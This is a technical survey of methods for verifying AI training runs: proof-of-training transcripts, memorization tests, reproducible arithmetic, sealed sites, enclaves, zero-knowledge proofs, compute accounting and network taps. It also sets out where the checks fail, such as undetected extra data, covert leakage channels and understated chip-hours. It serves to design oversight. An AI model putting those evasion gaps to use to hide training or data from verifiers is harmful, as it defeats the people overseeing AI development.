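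According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), later researchers showed that the early schemes accepted some false records that took little compute to produce. The paper lists two open problems: making the schemes more robust and keeping them practical for very large training runs. Since then, researchers have required the prover to commit to more in advance, found tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment, and reduced the allowed difference between the re-run and the record. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) takes the first approach, committing the prover to the data and the course of training beforehand.

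### Tying the record to the chips

A regulator faces a harder problem than a court deciding who owns a model, because the suspect has the true record, wants to submit a false one, and may be willing to spend more than the original training cost to make it convincing. Shavit calls the required evidence a proof-of-training-transcript, and his 2023 proposal starts with the chips used for training.

Large models are spread over many chips, each holding a slice of the weights. Under Shavit's scheme, each chip's built-in software interrupts the work at random moments, copies the slice to storage and computes its hash. The software either stores the hash where the owner cannot change it, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. Inspectors later collect hashes from a sample of chips, ask the developer for a training transcript that leads to each of them, and re-run parts of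 that transcript. A transcript would be hard to fake because the invented run would have to produce the exact weights that a chip held at a random moment, and each slice contains millions or billions of numbers.

The chips would also log a hash of the settings and data at the start of training, when nobody knows which weights the snapshots will capture. Every run would have to start from weights generated from a short seed, so that a developer could not declare one long run as several short ones. Shavit also suggests that verifiers keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, because the developer has to commit to a transcript before it knows how the verifier will examine it.

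He presented this as a design with unsolved parts. Many chips sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security hardware, and no proven method could detect every false transcript at an acceptable cost.

### Proof-of-training-data and the memorization test

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, tested ways of checking a transcript on real language models. They begin by taking away the prover's freedom to choose its random seed. The prover hashes each piece of training data d₁, d₂, …, dₐ, joins the hashes together with a number r, and hashes the result:

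s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

The seed s determines the starting weights and the order of the data. The last items in that order become validation data, which the model never trains on. The prover may choose the 32-bit number r, so an honest developer can still repeat an experiment with different seeds.

Changing a single character in the dataset changes the seed, which puts the data in a completely different order. A forger therefore cannot design a passage to push the weights in a direction that helps them, because they have to choose the passage before knowing when the model will train on it or what the weights will be by then.

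The memorization test uses the fact that a model temporarily fits recent data better. Choi and colleagues measure this for a passage d and weights W as

M(d, W) = average loss on validation data − loss on d

A high M means the model predicts that passage unusually well. If the record is true, M should jump at the first checkpoint after the segment that contains the passage, then gradually fall. The verifier only has to run the saved models on a sample of the data, without training anything.

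The researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps, on about 8.8 billion tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. On average, memorization peaked where the record predicted. The effect was clearer in larger models. In the largest Pythia model, it was visible in a sample of 0.1% of the data and lasted to the end of training. In the smallest, it became faint towards the end.

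To check the order of the data, the verifier samples passages from a segment and counts how many show a larger jump in M than the median for the whole training set. If the recorded order were false, about half would. If 65 out of 100 do, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 0.2%.

The same measurements can reveal whether the prover skipped data it claims to have used. Skipped passages should look like validation data, so the jump in M for about 10% of them should fall within the range of the lowest tenth of the validation data. If only 2% of the passages sampled from a segment fall in that range, the prover can have skipped at most about a fifth of the segment. The researchers simulated training that left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment, and with a 1% sample the test consistently distinguished these runs from honest training. They also joined checkpoints from two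 separate runs into one false record. The weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data before it.

These tests take about 1.3% as much compute as training, plus whatever the verifier uses to re-run suspicious segments. The verifier computes four sets of losses, each on 1% as much data as the segment contains, and computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text (4 × 1% ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3%).

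The method is weakest at detecting extra data. When the researchers secretly added 50% more text to a segment, the memorization test showed nothing unusual, because a verifier can test only the passages it knows about. The added text did make the weights move further than in neighbouring segments, as did adding just 5% of a different kind of data, from the code-sharing site GitHub. The verifier would flag and re-run such a segment, but could miss smaller additions. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or deliberately inserted backdoors. A small forbidden dataset mixed into ordinary training is similarly hard to detect, so the verifier still has to re-run randomly chosen segments that look normal.

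### Why honest re-runs disagree

Verifiers need a tolerance because two runs of the same code on the same data usually produce slightly different weights. Computers store decimal numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because the sum rounds down each time, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

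*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows the same effect in the number formats used for AI training. In its example, adding 10.02, about 13.163 and 0.2 and rounding the sum to 16 bits gives about 23.391 in one order and 23.375 in another. AI chips split long sums among thousands of threads, and different chips split them differently. Delays in reading memory can also change the order. Srivastava and colleagues trained with the same software, seed and deterministic settings on three types of chip and still got a different result on each.

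The differences then feed into later steps. Jia and colleagues report in their poster that repeating a single step produces an error close to zero, but that the randomness grows in proportion to the number of steps. Longer segments let the prover store fewer checkpoints, but may therefore need a wider tolerance. Storage is a serious constraint. Shavit estimated that one checkpoint of a large model could take terabytes, and at that size 10,000 checkpoints would take at least 10,000 terabytes.

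A tight tolerance risks rejecting honest provers, while a loose one leaves room for false records. One of the rules of thumb in *Proof-of-Learning* sets it at the average size of a few training updates. Choi and colleagues measure the error relative to how far the weights moved:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

Here Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the recorded checkpoints, and Ŵᵢ is the result of the re-run. An error of 0.01 means the re-run's final weights differ from the recorded ones by 1% of the distance the weights moved during the segment. If a segment fails, Choi and colleagues suggest repeating it several times to see whether the recorded weights lie clearly outside the normal spread of the re-runs.

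### Making re-runs match exactly

Srivastava and colleagues removed the differences between chips' results. Their trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each intermediate step. The discrepancies begin in the last digits, so rounding usually erases them. When a value lies close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers, one chip may round up and another down, so the trainer records which way it rounded and the auditor rounds the same way. The method produced identical weights on three types of chip for an image model with 23 million weights and a GPT-2 model with 117 million.

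When re-runs match exactly, the verifier can compare hashes and doesn't need a tolerance. *SEDULity* (2025), a design for a blockchain based on useful training work, has each verifier re-run a random selection of stages and compare hashes. Exact matching also makes disputes easier to settle. If the auditor has repeated the whole run and got a different result, the two sides can compare hashes at the halfway point, then keep halving the segment that contains the first divergence. With 10,000 checkpoints, finding the disputed segment takes about 14 comparisons. A judge can then re-run only that segment to decide whether the trainer or the auditor is at fault.

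Exact matching is simpler when the verifier uses the same type of chip as the prover, because software can then fix the order of addition. Fixing the order slows training by an amount that depends on the software. *DASH* (2026) reports that attention, one of the main computations in a language model, lost up to 37.9% of its speed. The paper's improved scheduling sped up the fixed-order version of attention's backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, by a factor of up to 1.28. If both figures applied to the same case, attention would still lose about 20% of its speed. The whole run would lose less, because attention is only part of the work.

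According to *DASH*, companies increasingly train deterministically as standard practice. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek says that it built deterministic software for pretraining, later training and ordinary use of the model, with "minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek wanted reproducible runs to help find bugs and keep training stable, so a rule requiring them might add little burden for a developer that already wants them.

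### Calibrating the tolerance and recording every step

When the chips differ, a verifier can measure how much results vary between honest runs. Su and colleagues did this on ten types of graphics processor and used the measurements to set a boundary for acceptable differences. They compare gradients, the adjustments computed from each batch of data, because later operations can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. They also examine the whole distribution of differences, since a single distance measure can hide a large change in a few places.

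Their method caught every tested case of skipped data, outdated updates, reduced precision and tampered data, and it withstood an attacker who knew the rules. It can use checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, which cut storage by a factor of almost 2,000 in one test. The audit added 14.3% to the computation. The researchers claim only that the method detects deviations visible in the gradients. They tested it on fine-tuning jobs ordered by a customer, who fixes the data and settings in advance, whereas a regulator would usually have to accept the developer's choices of both.

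False alarms remain a problem even with a well-measured boundary. Su and colleagues report that honest work failed less than 0.5% of the time when the training configuration stayed fixed. If each honest segment independently had a 0.5% chance of failing, about 78% of audits with 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm. At 0.055%, the average they found when they reused the boundary under other conditions, the figure would be about 15%. After a single failure, auditors should therefore do another re-run before accusing anyone.

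*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records every training step instead of only occasional checkpoints. A program running alongside the training projects the weights onto a fixed set of random directions and stores a hash of the result. A false step should either alter this hash or change many weights, which would make it easier for a re-run to detect. The program re-runs randomly chosen steps during training, so it can discard the full data for the others. On a model with 2 billion weights, this took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory.

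A verifier with access to the data can also use these records to check whether the training included a particular text, but not whether it included a translation of that text. The fast version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on its own machines, an assumption that a rival state would be unlikely to accept.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder

In RL, the prover cannot commit to all of its data in advance, because the model generates much of it during the run. Choi and colleagues excluded RL from their method for this reason, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitments to it.

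A developer could still commit to each batch of attempts and scores before using it to update the weights. Re-running the update would then work much as it does in pretraining. But the verifier would also have to confirm that the recorded checkpoint generated those attempts. If they came from another company's model, the supposed RL run would be distillation.

Regenerating the attempts is difficult because small numerical differences can lead to very different text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token and uses those probabilities to pick one at random. A tiny change in the probabilities can occasionally change which token is picked, and everything after it may then be different. Even with the same seed and chip, the probabilities can depend on how many other prompts the chip is processing, because the software may add numbers in a different order for a larger batch.

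Batch-invariant software prevents this by giving each prompt the same result whatever else is in the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early version produced identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. The team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced this loss to about 34%. The team also made an entire RL training process reproducible, working with another project. *Detent* (2026) aims to make text generation for RL batch-invariant at close to normal speed.

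These modes do not yet work equally well in every software setup. *Vosti* (2026) tested whether programs produce the same numbers when they read a text all at once as when they generate it token by token. This matters to a verifier because reading a recorded attempt is faster than generating it again. For one 8-billion-weight Llama model, SGLang's deterministic mode produced matching numbers in every case with one version of its attention software, but in only 3 of 384 cases with another. The record therefore has to specify the exact software, including components like this one.

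Developers have their own reasons to fix these differences. They often use one program to generate the attempts and another to update the weights, and the two can compute different probabilities for the same token. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes this mismatch as a widely recognised cause of unstable training. *Detent* lists several projects that have made the two programs' results match exactly, and two methods, TOPLOC and DiFR, that verify a model's output without requiring an exact match.

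The verifier also has to re-run the grader on the recorded attempts. This is easy if the grader is a program that checks a numerical answer, but a language model grader has the same reproducibility problems as the model in training. If the task involved live websites or other outside systems, nobody may be able to recreate them, so the record has to include everything the model received from them. These tools cover separate parts of an RL run, but there still seems to be no tested equivalent of Choi and colleagues' seed, which ties the prover to a single history of the data before training begins.

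## Checking a training run without revealing its secrets

Re-running a segment of training requires the weights, the code and the data, which are what a developer most wants to protect. A verifier that receives one checkpoint has a copy of the model from that point in training and could continue training it.

Researchers have proposed three ways to check a training run without revealing its secrets. The two sides can build a sealed site where computers re-run a segment of the training and release only a verdict. The developer can train inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor, and have the chip sign a report of the software it loaded. Or the developer can keep everything private and provide a zero-knowledge proof that it trained the model as claimed.

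| Method | What goes in | What the verifier learns | What the two sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed site | Checkpoints, code and data for the segments under test | Pass or fail, and the hashes of suspicious records | Their own computers, the guards, and optical parts that both can inspect |
| Enclave | The whole run | A signed hash of the software, with the chip's identity and firmware version | The chip maker, and everyone with physical access to the chip |
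| Zero-knowledge proof | Secret values, which stay on the developer's machines | That the committed values satisfy agreed equations | The mathematics, the equations and the program that checks the proof |

### Sealed evaluation sites

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a site for rival states that would sit inside the prover's own data centre. It would contain at least three small clusters, cut off from all other networks. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last, and each uses different hardware and software. A check would go roughly like this:

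1. The verifier sends in the hashes it wants to check, over a link that carries light in only one direction.
2. The prover supplies the records behind those hashes, along with the details needed to repeat the arithmetic, such as the type of chip, the software versions and the batch sizes.
3. Optical splitters copy everything to all the clusters. Each cluster checks the records against the hashes and repeats the computation.
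4. If the results agree, the verdict leaves through a relay that the prover controls. The relay sends the signal out afresh at a random time, which removes any message hidden in its timing or shape. The verifier's cluster gets a copy back to confirm that the relay did not change the verdict.

The splitters can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, so both sides can inspect them. Computer chips are much harder to inspect, and few countries can make their own AI chips. The draft therefore proposes giving each side its own small, simple device that sends the inputs to a fast commercial chip but withholds the result the prover claimed, so that a tampered chip can't just repeat that result.

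If the clusters disagree, nothing leaves the site and the two sides investigate. This could leak a little information, because the verifier's cluster could give a wrong answer on purpose, and each fault can convey one bit. The draft suggests agreeing on a maximum number of faults. A truthful verdict could also reveal a trade secret if the verifier could ask anything, such as whether the run used a particular optimizer. Both sides would therefore have to approve the inspection programs.

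The draft aims for verification to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Re-running 300 of 10,000 segments on each of three clusters would take 9% as much computation as the original run. Dividing the run into ten times as many segments and still re-running only 300 would reduce this to 0.9%, but the prover would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. Imitating one chip's rounding on another takes additional computation, and the existing software for this is an unoptimized prototype for running models rather than training them.

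Limiting how much information can physically leak out of a data center may be fairly cheap. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that metal enclosures, power-line filters, jamming, sensors and inspections could together limit hidden communication to a few thousand bits per second. The parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks worth about $32 million, or 0.1 to 0.5% of the racks' value. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and taking apart ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware. These figures come from three weeks of research, and MIRI expects states would want to build and attack a prototype before relying on the design.

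At 5,000 bits per second, copying a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take more than three years, but a 5,000-character description of a new training method, about 40,000 bits, would leak in eight seconds. MIRI set its limit to keep a prover from smuggling the results of secret work out of a monitored cluster, and a few kilobits per second are of little use for that. The *System overview* draft, however, allows practically no leakage of secrets to the verifier. An evaluation site would therefore need stricter shielding than MIRI priced, although there would be far less hardware to shield.

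*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway for data entering and leaving a cluster, but says that trying to block every leaked bit is likely futile. Even with the gateway, someone could signal through the timing or order of messages, hide information in a model's outputs, or pass off a deliberate failure as a hardware fault.

Arms control offers a precedent in CIVET, a system that analyses radiation from a nuclear warhead on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and gives the inspectors only a go or no-go answer. But CIVET performs one fixed measurement, while a site for checking AI training has to run large programs that are updated as the rules change.

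### Enclaves and signed attestations

The hardware isolates or encrypts an enclave's memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Cloud companies already rent enclaves to customers who want to keep their data private from the cloud company. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how a chip can also report what it is running, which is called attestation. As the machine starts up, it hashes each layer of software and adds the hash to a running record. The chip then signs a report containing this record, the chip's firmware version and a new number from the verifier. The number prevents the operator from reusing an old report.

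The verifier compares the record with the hash of a program it has approved. This shows which program started, but the program's behaviour may also depend on settings it reads later. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized such gaps when it audited WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service. For training, the approved program would also have to hash the settings, the data, the starting weights and each checkpoint, and include those hashes in what the chip signs. Otherwise the attestation would not show what the program had trained on.

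The chip's signature can be trusted only if its key stays secret. Manufacturers such as Nvidia, Intel and AMD put a secret key in each chip and certify that key. Anyone who obtains such a key, or can certify new ones, could sign a report about a computation that never took place, even without the chip. An auditor checking an American company may be willing to trust Nvidia, but a Chinese ministry checking the same company would also have to believe that the US government had not obtained Nvidia's keys.

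The prover also has the chip in its own building. Engineers designed enclaves mainly to withstand software attacks, and Gloria Z thinks a state could relatively easily extract keys by tapping the connection between a processor and its memory.

Enclaves do not yet scale to frontier training. Nvidia's H100 has an enclave mode, but the weights of the largest models take up several terabytes, far more than one chip can hold. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes current enclaves as typically unsuitable for large-scale training, or even for running the most powerful models. Enclaves may improve for commercial reasons, because Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use them to assure users that the company cannot read their AI conversations.

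### A zero-knowledge proof of one training step

Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts w·x for an input x, when the right answer is y. A training step changes the weight to

w′ = w − ¼(w·x − y)·x

With w = 3, x = 2 and y = 4, the model predicts 6, which is 2 too high. The step lowers the weight by ¼ × 2 × 2 = 1. The new weight is 2, and the model now predicts 4.

To prove this step without revealing the numbers, the prover first commits to w, x, y and w′. It hashes each one together with a long random number, because the verifier could otherwise find w by hashing 1, 2, 3 and so on until one matched. The two sides also agree on a constraint system, a list of equations that all hold only if the step is correct:

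- p = w·x
- e = p − y
- g = e·x
- 4(w − w′) = g

The prover's secret numbers satisfy all four equations: 6 = 3·2, 2 = 6 − 4, 4 = 2·2 and 4(3 − 2) = 4. If the prover had committed to w′ = 1 instead, the last equation would be 8 = 4, which is false.

The proof must then show that the equations hold for the committed numbers. Many systems turn the numbers into polynomials so that two polynomials are identical only if every equation holds. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the verifier picks one of 2¹²⁸ points at random after the prover has committed, a false claim passes with probability at most about 3 × 10⁻³³. Random terms added to the polynomials keep the numbers secret.

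The verifier now knows that the new weight follows from the old one and the data, but not whether the rules allowed that data. To let the verifier check this too, the prover could run a data classifier inside the proof. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because a real training step involves trillions of multiplications, and each one needs constraints.

### What researchers have proved so far

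*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) defined the goal as proving that a committed model is the correct result of training on a committed dataset, while revealing nothing else about either. Early work on full training dealt with image networks of up to tens of millions of weights, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026).

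For language models, the largest proofs of training steps cover only LoRA fine-tuning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, a system that took about 250 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single step for a model with 13 billion weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports 16.8 seconds per step with a small LoRA correction and 31.2 seconds with one twice the size. At the faster rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours, but a laptop verified the final proof for a whole run in less than a fifth of a second.

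Some systems called proofs of training show much less than others about how a model was trained. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs of every update from proofs that a finished checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor picks. The computation needed for a checkpoint proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps, but a model trained on forbidden data could also pass. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. Those times are for one challenge of 512 tokens, so they cannot be compared with the time needed to prove a whole run.

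Most of these systems also prove a slightly different computation from the one the chip performed. They use exact whole-number arithmetic and leave out the chip's rounding, so the weights they prove may differ slightly from those the run produced.

Estimates of the overhead vary widely. The *System overview* draft cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. At the chip's theoretical peak, the pass itself would take about 0.17 seconds, so the proof took roughly 4,700 times as long. For training, Baker and colleagues put the overhead at about 500,000 times.

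### Whether a millionfold overhead is tolerable

In an informal online discussion in 2026, one participant argued that even a millionfold overhead might be acceptable. They had proved single output tokens from tiny models, including the chip's exact rounding, and each proof took over a million times as long as the original computation. A data centre that used 0.1% of its computing power for proofs could prove one token in a billion. The verifier would choose the tokens at random after the prover had committed to all of them, so a cheat could expect to produce only about a billion false tokens before being caught. The participant first estimated that these could carry a few gigabytes of hidden information, then raised the estimate to tens of terabytes because the model also stores intermediate results for each token, but still did not find this too worrying.

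Another participant, who had asked specialists about the idea, replied that a proof might have to cover every earlier token in the context. With an average context of 10,000 tokens, proofs would then take about 10,000 times as much computation. The first participant answered that the prover could also commit to the stored results for earlier tokens and then prove only the latest step. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* also describes recent systems that prove a whole generated sequence at once, so this objection now looks less serious.

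The reply also mentioned faulty circuits, which are constraint systems with missing equations. If someone left the last line out of the example above, the prover could commit to any new weight and still produce a valid proof. Checking the proof would not reveal the mistake, so experts have to check the equations directly.

The discussion was about running models. The argument is weaker for training, because a training run has far fewer steps than a data centre produces tokens. In a run of 100,000 steps, 0.1% of the computation equals 100 steps. If proving a computation takes a million times as much compute as performing it, that is enough to prove only one ten-thousandth of a single step. Sampling can therefore work only if the verifier can check small pieces of a step.

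### The 2026 proposal for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed a system based on such small checks. They estimate that it would add about 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights.

Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the model and procedure. At every step, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer, and the auditor's device hashes the traffic between machines. The auditor later picks an operation and some random entries in its result. The developer re-runs that part of the computation on its own chips and proves that the chosen entries match the hashes and follow from the inputs, including the rounding. If the auditor checks 4,605 entries, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the result's entries is about 10⁻²⁰, but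 the chance of missing one that affects only 0.01% is 63%.

| Part of the system | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic repeatable | 1.6–8.2% slower training | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated, assuming better software |
| Proving one operation | 20 seconds on 1,024 chips, $12 | Calculated |
| Proving one full step | 7 hours on 1,024 chips, $14,000 | Calculated |
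| 10,610 checks, ten of them full steps | $326,000 | Calculated |

Most of the 2 to 10% overhead therefore comes from making training repeatable, so it is a poor guide to the cost of proofs. If a $100 million run has 100,000 steps, each step costs about $1,000. Proving one step would cost about $14,000, even if the proof covered only a sample of the computation within the step, and proving every step would cost about $1.4 billion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their overhead as about 100,000 times lower than Baker and colleagues' estimate, but much of that difference comes from checking only a sample.

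The calculations assume that each chip can process about a million constraints per second, which the researchers admit may be optimistic. Nobody has yet proved backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to change the weights, for a full language model with the chip's own rounding. The researchers call this their riskiest milestone and say a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the system. They also need a way to match the network traffic to the values inside the model. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years, compared with six to ten years for new chips designed for verification.

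The design covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all of their weights for every token. That excludes mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. It also excludes reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centres.

A cap on computation would be one of the easier rules to enforce with this system. Each proof could update a running total of FLOP and show that the total was still below the limit. If a developer secretly trained on twice the declared data, half the training steps would use undeclared data, and checking seven random steps would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a cap would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

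Without the auditor's network device, a developer could commit to a consistent set of values for a computation that its chips never performed, and every proof would pass. So even a system based on cryptography needs equipment in the data centre that the verifier can trust.

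## Finding training that was never declared

Even a flawless proof of one training run does not rule out a second run on the same chips a month later. To rule that out, a verifier has to account for how every chip was used at all times.

### The compute balance sheet

For an honest operator, the chip time available over any period must equal the time it declares:

chips × hours = declared training + declared inference + idle time

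Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer users. If the verifier can count the chips and confirm the three entries on the right, whatever is missing from the total is undeclared work.

Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use it to prove that it never trained a model above some FLOP threshold. The developer would provide a verified receipt for every job in its data centres. The receipts would show that no job was part of a training run above the threshold, and that the jobs' total FLOP matches what the chips could deliver. A centre that runs physics simulations could use a month's receipts to show that it did no AI work that month.

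The accounts have to be quite precise. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If 5% of those hours are unexplained and the chips run at 40% of their peak speed, they could provide about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Two months of this would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap that Scher and colleagues proposed.

Governments mostly rely on developers to report these figures accurately. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had an independent technical way to verify the amount of computation a developer reports, or to check whether it has reported every run. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types and network use for billing, and a verifier could use those records today. But each company's records cover only its own customers, and developers that own their data centres don't appear in them.

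Chips that counted their own FLOP would make the accounts much easier to check. H100s already have such counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant metering, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough.

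### Checking the figures for DeepSeek-V3

A verifier can estimate the training entry from a few published numbers. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token applies only to the weights it uses for each token. DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 gives about 37 billion of these active weights, out of 671 billion, and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

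6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek reports that pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The H800 is an export version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed, about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Over those 9.6 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or roughly 35% of the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak speed, and the average was about 17% of that higher peak.

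Both figures are believable. For comparison, Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights. A result above 100% would have been impossible, while 3% would have suggested that the chips were also doing something else.

This test catches only large discrepancies. If the H800s had run at 43% of their 16-bit peak, they would have delivered 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 0.8 × 10²⁴ more than the declared training needed, and almost enough for a separate run at the proposed cap. A developer could also understate both the tokens and the chip-hours, and the ratio would look normal. To rule this out, the verifier must confirm the tokens by re-execution and the hours by an independent count of the chips.

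The calculation also covers only the declared run. DeepSeek says its total excludes earlier research and trial runs. Its cluster of 2,048 H800s can provide about 17.9 million chip-hours a year, and the official training of V3, including the later stages, used 2.788 million of them, or about 16%. The other 84% could have gone to inference, experiments, idle time or another large model.

Undeclared training may go undetected even when the compute totals balance. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that neither a model's total training FLOP nor the split between training and inference is enough to catch covert development. A verifier also needs evidence about individual jobs.

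### How training and inference differ physically

Declared inference is hard to confirm because it consists of a huge number of private conversations. Several proposals therefore rely on physical signs of training. Whether an agreement should permit only inference is a political question, but any such agreement would depend on telling inference apart from training.

Training and inference differ most clearly in the traffic between machines. In large-scale training, many copies of the model each process part of a batch, then combine their gradients so that all copies make the same update. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) calculate this traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Its gradient takes up about 1.34 terabytes in 16-bit numbers. If a step takes ten seconds, each copy has to send and receive a combined total of more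 than 250 gigabytes per second. During inference, the copies don't need to communicate with each other. A group of 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens per second, exchanges only about 1.4 megabytes per second with the outside.

Training also takes more memory than running a model. Running a model in 8-bit arithmetic takes one byte per weight, plus working memory for each conversation. Training it takes 8 to 16 bytes per weight, by Lucid Computing's figures, because the chips must also hold the optimizer's state. A model with 671 billion weights therefore needs 5 to 11 terabytes for training, compared with 0.7 terabytes plus working memory for running.

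Power use is a weaker clue. A large training run draws a high, steady load for weeks. BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. But Ansari points out that climate simulations and financial models can have similar power use, and that no published study has measured how often a power-based detector would raise a false alarm. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculates a worst-case upper bound on how much work could be hidden, which becomes about twenty times tighter as the verifier adds restrictions. To get the tightest bound, the verifier has to read the data that the declared work used and make assumptions about what kind of work a cheater would hide.

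Combining several signals works better. According to Ansari, classifiers that use power, network and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody was disguising the work in those tests, and researchers have not systematically tested the classifiers on disguised work. Even without disguise, a 5% error rate would produce about 50 false alarms in a data centre that ran 1,000 permitted jobs.

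### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, often by splitting the light in an optical fibre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes tapping every link between a data centre and the outside world and giving the verifier hashes of all the traffic. The prover keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover must show, inside a sealed evaluation site, that its declared program turns the recorded input into the recorded output.

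If 0.1% of records are false, a verifier who checks 3,200 at random has a 96% chance of finding a false one, however much traffic there was. The chance falls to 0.3% if only one record in a million is false.

Taps at the edge of a data centre are meant to stop the results of secret training from leaving, since the prover would have to explain the traffic that carried them. They don't directly prevent the training itself. Taps on the cables between machines would provide more direct evidence, because they could capture the numbers the chips exchange during the computation. Either way, inspectors have to make sure there are no other cables or radio links.

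The design is for data centres with 100,000 chips or more, but it has not been built yet. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Parts of the system are further along. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo Design, have built prototypes with physical taps. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* examines whether the device should hash everything on the wire or only the content of each message.

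Tapping the fast links between chips is harder. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists several open questions, including whether the signal would need amplifying after a splitter diverts part of the light and whether manufacturers could produce enough taps in time. He recommends first demonstrating the taps in a data centre that does only inference.

### Bandwidth limits between racks

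A simpler option is to limit how much data passes between groups of chips, without reading the data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried this on two machines with two A100 chips each. Training a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a small mixture-of-experts model produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic per second between the machines. Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation produced the most inference traffic, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second, so an alarm at 1 megabyte per second could separate inference from training.

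One ordinary part of inference, loading the model onto the chips, did exceed the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts or sending the weights through a server that the verifier trusts.

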